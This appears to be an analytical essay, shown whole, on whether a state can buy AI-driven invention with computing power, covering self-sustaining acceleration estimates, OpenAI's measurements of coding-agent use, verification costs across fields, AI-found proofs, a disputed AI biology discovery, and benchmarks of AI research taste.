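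A better model may raise the plateau when more spending on an old one would not. METR (2026) notes that new models tend to reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached however much was spent on them. Up to a point, a state can compensate for a weaker model by running it for longer on each task, but this is inefficient. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute, and that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens. A state with many chips and a second-rate model would therefore have less research capacity than its chips suggest, and the shortfall would be greatest on long, hard tasks.

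### Whether a lead feeds on itself

Better AI can do research, so each improvement may bring the next one sooner. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) explains that some writers use the term for any feedback at all, and others only for feedback strong enough to cause explosive or fully autonomous growth. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the term self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI progress keeps speeding up without additional researchers or chips. If that happened, a state could buy its chips once and watch its lead grow, whereas otherwise it would have to keep paying for more chips or researchers.

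Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three steps, each with a number for how strongly one thing responds to another. The loop sustains itself if:

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last number, a response of 6.5, comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. It corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 points in a model's score each time training compute doubles. The economists assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

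They have almost no evidence for the middle number, so they calculate how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart on the index.

Actual gains seem to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little measurable benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with AI, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overstated their speedup. If they worked only twice as fast, the gain would be about 4% per point.

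This is only slight evidence that the loop is still too weak. The 9% is an average over a period in which the returns were rising, and if the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%. The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort as a whole has been growing faster than assumed, each unit of effort has achieved less, and the threshold is higher. The calculation also predates METR's October assessment of Anthropic, in which METR found that AI had sped up the company's research considerably.

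Tadepalli approaches the same question by separating capability from efficiency, and finds that an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If AI only gets cheaper to run, the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips are spread across more tasks and the AI workforce doesn't grow. Capability appears to be improving more than fast enough, but efficiency is close to the threshold. At a fixed level of performance, AI needs about 2.5 times less compute each year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these two growth rates is 1.07, and a ratio below 1 means that progress eventually slows.

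To allow for errors in the data, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, since it depends on the chosen ranges. The rate of efficiency progress, on which estimates differ by a factor of ten, accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest progress did.

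Both papers place AI research near the threshold, but their agreement adds little evidence because they use some of the same estimates of algorithmic progress and staff growth. Both are also weakened by the fact that some algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs. Past progress may therefore have depended more on growing compute than it seems, and better algorithms might achieve less on a fixed stock of chips.

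The threshold matters less to a state that is buying chips than the attention it gets suggests, because both papers hold the stock of chips constant. If AI did nearly all the research and Tadepalli's efficiency ratio were 0.9, progress on a fixed stock of chips would gradually slow down. But more efficient software would supply nine-tenths of the necessary growth in research effort, and the state could keep up today's pace by adding about 9% more compute a year. At 0.45, the low end of Tadepalli's range, it would have to add about 60% a year, which is expensive but still much slower than the current growth in the world's AI computing capacity. So a state could buy a lead with computing power even if progress would slow down without new chips, as long as experiments don't become the bottleneck and the state can go on buying chips.

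The threshold matters more for how large a lead can become. If the ratio stays below 1, a state with ten times its rival's chips ends up with software that is better by some fixed multiple, but if the ratio is above 1, that multiple keeps growing. Chan and colleagues calculate what might follow full automation, using estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for a similar ratio. Each doubling of software quality would take about three-quarters as long as the last, and AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. A rival that began six months behind would still be six months behind, but that gap would then equal five years of progress at today's pace. The calculation assumes that no other bottleneck appears, and its estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they may overstate software's contribution.

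A lead can also reinforce itself financially, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies, although outside investors still finance most of the spending. A closed state whose AI finds few foreign customers would have to rely on taxes or oil revenue instead. But it might build data centres more easily, because an autocrat can usually ignore local opposition. In the United States, such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

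### Narrow and broad capabilities

The feedback loop needs AI that is good at improving AI, and such a system may not be good at much else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. A state could therefore have accelerating progress in training methods and rising benchmark scores while its hospitals and factories gained much less.

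They think this kind of lopsided progress is more likely in the near term. It would be fastest where a computer can easily check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics, and it might also produce new materials through computational chemistry. Progress elsewhere depends on how much of each gain in algorithms carries over to other work. If a growing share of each gain stays inside AI research, broad capabilities can grow at a steady or even falling rate while narrow ones accelerate.

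The acceleration might not last even within AI research. AI helps more with some parts of the work than with others, and the easy gains run out. For example, if kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, already run at half the speed the hardware allows, no researcher can do more than double their speed. AI agents might exhaust such gains in a few months and then make no faster progress than before, until they learned to design better model architectures, which are much harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes growth spurts. From outside, the start of a growth spurt would look much like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, so a government might spend heavily on chips just as the gains were about to run out.

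Chan and colleagues point out that in biology, AI may have to learn from real-world results that are slower, noisier and more expensive than a trial training run. But the gap between narrow and broad capabilities could close suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while optimizing for benchmark scores, might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use, which could help a biologist learn far more from each slow experiment.

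## What AI systems can already discover, and at what price

In Tadepalli's formula, the value of extra chips depends mostly on the share of research tasks that AI can do, which outsiders can't observe directly. The closest thing to a public measurement comes from OpenAI, which reported twice in 2026 on how its own researchers use coding agents. These are AI systems that write and run programs for minutes or hours to finish an assigned task.

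### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday they put in themselves. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

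Running time is a poor measure of research, because an agent that spends all night rerunning a broken test adds a workday or more to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that the extra hours produce a matching increase in scientific output. In August the average active experimenter ran more experiments than in any other month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, even though the company had paused some training that summer for safety reasons. But researchers also had many more chips to run experiments on.

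Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once. A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives rates for tasks that agents finished without any help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) set out the main figures:

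| Measure | Earlier | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Success without help, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Daily use by the median researcher | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 (October) |

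Better agents may not explain the whole rise in success. OpenAI itself warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, and someone who has learned which tasks an agent can handle will see more successes even if the agent stays the same.

The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't measure how much of all research AI can do. Researchers presumably keep the tasks they expect an agent to botch. In September, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August comes closer to that measure because it covers all of the company's research, though it rests partly on ratings that Claude itself produced.

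Success also varied greatly with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Agents are also good at troubleshooting. Attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. An average success rate doesn't show these differences, and the work that agents do badly can hold up a whole project.

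OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without, the agents raise each person's output by about two-thirds. By this rough estimate, 5.7 workdays of agent time add two-thirds of a researcher's day. If that agent time costs $2,400, a full extra researcher-day costs about $3,600, or $900,000 over a working year.

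This estimate mixes medians with averages and relies on a hypothetical question, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. A state that owned its chips would also pay less than list price. Even at $900,000 a year each, a rich government could afford thousands of these extra researchers. But the estimate applies to teams that already include some of the world's best AI researchers, so a state without such people can't use it to predict what agents would achieve alone.

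### What it costs to check an answer

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time fails 54% of the time, and somebody has to find out which has happened. Suppose agents succeed at a fraction p of tasks, and a person needs c hours to check each attempt. Each good result then costs this many hours of human time:

c / p

Take a three-hour task with p at 0.46. If checking takes half an hour, each success costs about 65 minutes of a researcher's time, and delegating saves nearly two hours. If checking takes an hour and a half, each success costs almost 3.3 hours, and the researcher would have been quicker working alone. (Real cases are a little kinder, since a failed attempt may contain something useful.)

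When a computer checks the results, the cost per check, c, is close to zero, and a low success rate hardly matters. A state can run a thousand attempts, discard 990 and pay only for the chips. When checking takes a laboratory and an expert, each further attempt has to wait for both. Automated checking therefore matters most to a state with too few scientists to check the results.

Scientists outside the AI companies still do much of this checking themselves. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests with questions, checks or corrections, and did so more often when the request required more expertise. Over half of the average scientist's messages concerned reading and writing, so most of this use is far from automated discovery.

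Fields differ enormously in how a researcher can find out that a result is right:

| Field | Usual check | Main cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer verifies a formal proof | Translating the proof into formal language |
| Software | Automated tests run the program | Writing tests that catch the important errors |
| AI research | A trial training run produces a score | Chips, and larger runs to see whether the gain lasts |
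| Biology | A laboratory makes the molecule or grows the cells | Equipment, skilled staff and waiting |
| Medicine | Patients take part in trials | Years of treatment and observation |

### Mathematics

The evidence that compute can buy discoveries is strongest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

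People still have to confirm that the theorem at the end of such a file is the Riemann hypothesis, but its statement is far shorter than its proof would be. With a proof checker, even Popper's Robinson Crusoe, who has no one else to check his work, could do mathematics. A government that has driven out its critics would therefore lose little in mathematics, since the checker will reject a false proof even if officials favor it.

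OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, also with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast algorithm can do it. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her opinion is evidence that the proof does more than recombine known techniques.

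These two successes are part of a broader pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong user djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the best single year had four. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by search alone, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

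The change was also sudden. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis and instead got a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved", which was reasonable at the time. Alpöge released the proof about three months later.

Neither company seems to have published the compute cost of its most famous proof. The best available figure is for ten earlier results that OpenAI announced in August. Each solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten would cost roughly $2,000 at customer prices, or about $200 per result.

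The $200 figure appears to exclude failed attempts. Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it attempted, and the company's researchers had tried it without success on the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. If the success rate was in that range and a failure cost as much as a success, each solved problem cost between $4,000 and $20,000. Even the higher figure is less than many universities pay a doctoral student for a year. Failures may well cost more than successes, though, because a system that finds no solution can keep running until someone stops it.

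Epoch AI's list of open problems avoids some of this guesswork because anyone can count the failures. Each problem comes with a program that can check a proposed solution. In August, Understanding AI counted 3 of the 50 problems as solved, mostly the less interesting ones.

Some of the autumn's results were less secure than the two famous proofs. OpenAI published many others on 6 October, not all with formal versions. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. In mathematics too, finding mistakes without a machine check depends on readers able and willing to look for them.

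At these prices almost any government could pay for mathematical discoveries, which weakens the case for a huge stock of chips. If $20,000 can solve a decades-old problem, Portugal can afford it as easily as China, and the advantage goes to whoever has the right model. OpenAI, for example, obtained its results with models it had not released. The hardest problems may cost vastly more than the ten from August, in which case a large stock of chips would matter again. We would also need to know how the number of solved problems rises with spending before concluding that mathematical discovery can be fully bought with computing power, and neither company has published such a curve.

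### Biology

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, describes the find as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. As of early October its function was unknown.

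The search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or about 2,500 eight-hour workdays. Anthropic does not appear to have published the cost. OpenAI's figures for median spending and average running time imply roughly $400 per agent-workday. At that rate, the search would have cost about $1 million, though the two companies' agents may differ several-fold in price. Much of the work needed to turn the pattern into an invention was still to come, because someone has to make the enzymes, put them into cells and see what happens.

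A dispute soon began over whether Claude had made the discovery on its own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that researchers at the University of Copenhagen had already found much the same thing and had been sharing their unpublished work with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research there, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

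If the agents worked as independently as Anthropic suggested, they found in less than a day something that specialists had found but not yet published. Two groups searching similar data can easily arrive at the same pattern, and the coincidence would be some evidence that the pattern is real. In that case, a state could reasonably hope to buy more searches of this kind. But if Mestre is right about the guidance, people helped decide where to look, and a state without good biologists would have got less for the same money. If the Copenhagen work somehow reached the agents, they only caught up with existing research, and the result is not evidence of frontier innovation.

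Outsiders can't settle the matter without detailed records of what the agents saw and what people told them. In mathematics, a similar dispute would mostly be about credit, because a valid proof is valid whoever suggested the idea. The enzyme system has no comparable test yet, so even the value of the discovery is hard to judge.

Biological errors are also easy to miss. Anthropic lists several that can invalidate a result, such as taking coordinates from the wrong version of a genome or treating a partial genome as a complete one. A program with such a mistake may still run and produce a plausible answer. A state with few biologists might not notice the mistake until an expensive experiment failed.

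Protein design is more promising, because a laboratory can make a small protein fairly quickly and measure whether it sticks to its target. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude models used specialised software to design such proteins, called binders. In one set-up, the models had 48 hours and up to 12,500 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s, equivalent to about 260 chips running the whole time. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, this would cost at most $37,500, which is trivial for a government but far more than $200 for a theorem.

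Adaptyv Bio, a company that runs protein design competitions, judged that Claude had matched or surpassed expert designers at using openly available design tools. Its answer to whether AI could now cure all diseases was "no, not yet". A designed protein that binds its target in a test tube may still be toxic or do nothing useful in a patient, and only animal and human trials can show whether it is safe and effective.

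So in biology, computing power can generate candidates, but laboratory experiments are needed to find out which ones work. A rich state can build laboratories and fill them with robots, so in principle it can still buy invention in this field. But adding chips won't make its inventions arrive faster than its laboratories can run the experiments.

### When AI might do the whole job

People who follow these measurements closely disagree by more than a decade about when AI could replace researchers altogether. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given a 50% chance of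 this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates might be wrong or that bottlenecks might appear. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is a little later, in March 2028.

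The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best-known public study of that kind, but its headline figure of a doubled pace is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR also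 disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the remaining evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where progress may be well ahead of the rest of research. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

OpenAI's data give some further reason to doubt that AI doubled Anthropic's pace. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment on the November charts, observes that researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had grown roughly tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if the doubling were real, OpenAI should show a large gain as well. The argument is suggestive but weak, because researchers might be running larger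 or better-chosen experiments, which a simple count would miss.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are a good reason to take the early dates seriously, at least for AI research, where a computer can do much of the checking, as it can in mathematics. They give much less reason to expect the same in biology by 2028.

A government that wants to buy invention has to order chips before it knows which forecast is right, and advanced chips may stay competitive for only about five years. If the AI Futures Project is right, chips ordered now could spend most of their useful life running AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers. If Erdil's median forecast is right, those chips will be obsolete long before AI can do the whole job, and the state will still need good scientists in the meantime.

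## Whether AI systems can choose what to research

If a state still needs good scientists, it needs them mainly to decide what is worth researching. AI agents can write code and run experiments all night, but if neither they nor their owners can tell promising ideas from poor ones, adding chips only increases the amount of work done on poor ideas.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) counts choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results as parts of research taste. Taste is easy to confuse with knowledge, intelligence and skill in carrying out experiments, but a researcher can have all three and lack taste. A doctoral student may know every paper in the field, solve any problem the supervisor sets and write faultless code, and still spend four years on a question whose answer changes nothing.

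### Radford and the first-year students

Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year students could equal Alec Radford. The most likely reason is that they lack his taste in research ideas. Radford's GPT models began as a bet that a network trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text would pick up skills useful for other tasks. One of a hundred thousand first-year students might well propose the same thing, but the students would have no good way to tell that it deserved the computing power more than the other 99,999 proposals.

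The students could test all 100,000 ideas. At $10 a test, this would cost $1 million, and they might match Radford after all. At $10,000 a test, it would cost $1 billion, and Radford's judgement would be very valuable. The example is therefore convincing where tests are expensive, but much less so where they are cheap. Cheap tests also have to be accurate. The GPT idea worked best at large scale, so a $10 test might have missed it.

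In Tadepalli's model, weak workers contribute nothing to tasks they can't do. But research taste varies by degree, and researchers have begun to measure how much of it AI systems have.

### Who does the choosing now

At the leading companies, people still make the important choices. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites an assessment in which METR examined agents inside four leading companies and found no sign that any company left its research agenda or budget to them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes humans as having the advantage in taste and judgement "for now". Even in the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge guided the approach until a late stage.

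These reports describe how the companies work, which is not quite the same as what their AI can do, because a company full of outstanding researchers has little reason to hand over the decisions they are best at. The fact that high-level planning is a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents write also proves little, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment may run to thousands of lines.

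### Picking the better of two ideas

A simple test of an AI's research taste is to show it two ideas and ask which will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) did this with pairs of ideas that conference papers had compared on the same benchmarks. Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even when a program looked up earlier papers for them. After the team trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, the model picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer ones.

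Human specialists found this hard too. On 45 pairs of ideas from language-processing research, majority votes among five specialists picked the winner 22 times, and the trained system picked it 29 times. Counting only the best specialist for each topic, chosen in hindsight, raises the human score to 27. With so few pairs, the ranking could easily be luck, but the specialists' score is a reason not to assume that ordinary researchers have much of this skill. Published papers leave out most failures. On ideas from 35 unpublished projects, the system was 63.6% accurate.

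Greater general ability has not been enough to make models good at choosing research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best models for general agent work. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would succeed. Agreement among the researchers was only about 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs.

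### Ideas on paper and ideas in practice

AI systems can also supply the ideas, but reading a proposal is a poor way to judge it. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. Reviewers in an earlier study had scored the same ideas from the written proposals alone.

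| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on all four measures. They ended with lower scores than the human ideas, but with 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, that final difference could be due to chance.

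Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and current models would probably do better. The finding about reviewers is likely to hold for longer. Experts preferred the AI ideas before they were tried but not after, and on most measures an idea's scores before and after were only weakly related. A ministry that chose among AI proposals by reading them would probably do no better than those experts.

### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

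Recent models do much better when somebody else has picked the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight AI research tasks for 20 models and 24 human experts. Each contestant had 40 hours on one H100 chip and only proposed experiments. The same AI coder ran them for everyone, so programming skill made no difference. A model's score depended on how much chip time it needed to match the best expert on each task, so matching the expert in half the time scored 2.

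Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Since December 2025 the best models' scores have doubled about every three months.

Anthropic found a similar improvement in smaller decisions. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, suggested a better step than the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These percentages overstate the models' ability relative to researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly and another Claude model did the judging. Those two factors are less likely to explain the rise between the two models.

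The tasks in *TasteVal* were easier than real research in one important way, because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested scored half as much as before or slightly less, though four tasks are too few for certainty. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. None of the 540 final submissions contained a wholly new idea. The experts' submissions didn't either, so 40 chip-hours may be too little for anyone to invent something.

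Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Improving taste alone then kept AI progress speeding up in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. To get this result, they had to assume that skill at choosing problems, which they did not measure, improves as fast as their trend.

Kanke let six AI models choose what to research. Each model read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single researcher and once as a team. Separate AI systems attempted all 415 experiments, and AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. About two-thirds of all experiments built on the original paper, a quarter checked its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction.

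The models were not very good at picking their own best proposal. Their pick was the judges' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment the model had written down first was the favourite about as often. Kanke had no human researchers to compare them with, and people might also tend to write down their favourite first. Still, AI systems seem to have reached expert level at choosing experiments for a well-defined problem, though there is no comparable evidence that they can choose the problem as well as experts do.

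### Buying taste with compute

Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire. If they can learn it from past experiments, a state can pay for the experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered records of 2,653 trials in nine settings. They had a model read some of the records from a setting and then rank new ideas by how much each would help. Reading the records raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. In a separate test, records from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models ranked ideas slightly better with records than the strongest did without them, so records might help a state that can't get the best model.

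The trials took 171,862 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $516,000 at $3 an hour. A rich state could afford hundreds of collections of records like this one. But most of the records concern changes to the training of quite small models. An AI can learn from them which changes will raise a score, and somebody still has to decide which scores are worth pursuing.

The training material can also come from published results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes how 11,488 pairs of ideas from benchmark leaderboards were used to train models small enough to run on a single chip.

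A state can also use more inference compute to improve how an AI system chooses experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.0 chose better experiments the more it reasoned. Making it think at length between experiments raised its score by 38% and cost 53% more, but the estimate is so rough that the true gain could be zero.

Even modest taste goes a long way if an AI applies it repeatedly. Suppose a fraction p of ideas work, and a model shown one good idea and one bad one picks the good one with probability a. If it chooses between two random ideas, the chance that its choice works is:

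p² + 2p(1 − p)a

If one idea in ten works and the model picks the better of two ideas with 77% accuracy, the chance that its pick works rises from 10% to 15%. A knockout among 16 ideas has four such rounds, which raise the chance to 42%, so the state needs about 2.4 trials per success instead of 10. This assumes the model's mistakes are independent, but a bad idea that matches the model's biases can win every round.

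In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tried such a knockout on 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step an agent drafted 15 candidate programs, a model picked one, and only that one ran. The agent achieved in about 15 hours what otherwise took it 24, a useful saving but much smaller than the fourfold one in the example. Another version ran small pilot experiments before choosing. By the end it had gained about 70% as much as an agent that could run all 15 candidates at each step and keep the best, without those runs counting against its time. Foster and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model that any government can download.

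### Cheap trials, copies and a few good people

Poor choices also matter less when trials are cheap. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Cheap trials can make up for poor choices only if success in the trial predicts success in real use, and more realistic trials usually cost more.

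The owner of a model with good taste can put a copy in charge of every experiment, while a researcher like Radford can supervise only so many projects. But the copies don't add variety. For one of Kanke's papers, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, both as single researchers and as teams.

Models from different companies share preferences too. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked eight models to choose a project's next step from two options, the plan in the project's own paper and one from a similar paper. Depending on the model, 45% to 67.5% of answers favoured the project's own plan whichever option came first, compared with 25% expected from random answers. The project's own plan isn't necessarily better, so disagreeing with it isn't a mistake. But on 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four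 of the eight models firmly preferred the other option.

If the models' shared preference is wrong, buying models from several makers will not correct it. Ten thousand copies can run ten thousand experiments, but they may explore little more than a few hundred copies would. This is the kind of duplication that keeps λ below 1 in Jones's formula.

A state could instead hire a few people with good research taste and let AI do the rest. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good taste, people who spend most of their time setting directions can each steer far more work than before. Paying a hundred researchers $3.5 million each would cost $350 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on compute in four days.

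Money is therefore a small obstacle, and recognising the right people may be easier than it sounds. Officials can identify a proven researcher like Radford from his record, without the taste needed to spot the next one in a class of first-years. But someone who was right about one idea may be wrong about the next, and officials without taste would be slow to notice.

### DeepSeek and American salaries

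DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is good evidence that research taste can develop outside open societies, so a closed state need not import all of it. Epoch AI cites two of DeepSeek's inventions as signs of great research taste. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed, so running the model takes less memory. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has a model answer the same question several times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average, which removes the need for a second model to estimate a typical answer's score.

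DeepSeek made both inventions with much less computing power than its American rivals had, and in a country with little academic freedom. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing power may push such companies towards risky ideas for saving it, because a failed idea wastes more in a larger training run.

Both inventions adapt American work. MLA modifies the attention mechanism of Google's Transformer, and GRPO modifies a training algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017. The larger advances on Epoch AI's list, including modern Transformer-based language models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Those companies worked in an open society, which bolder research taste may require, but they also had the most compute, so the list doesn't show which factor explains their larger advances.

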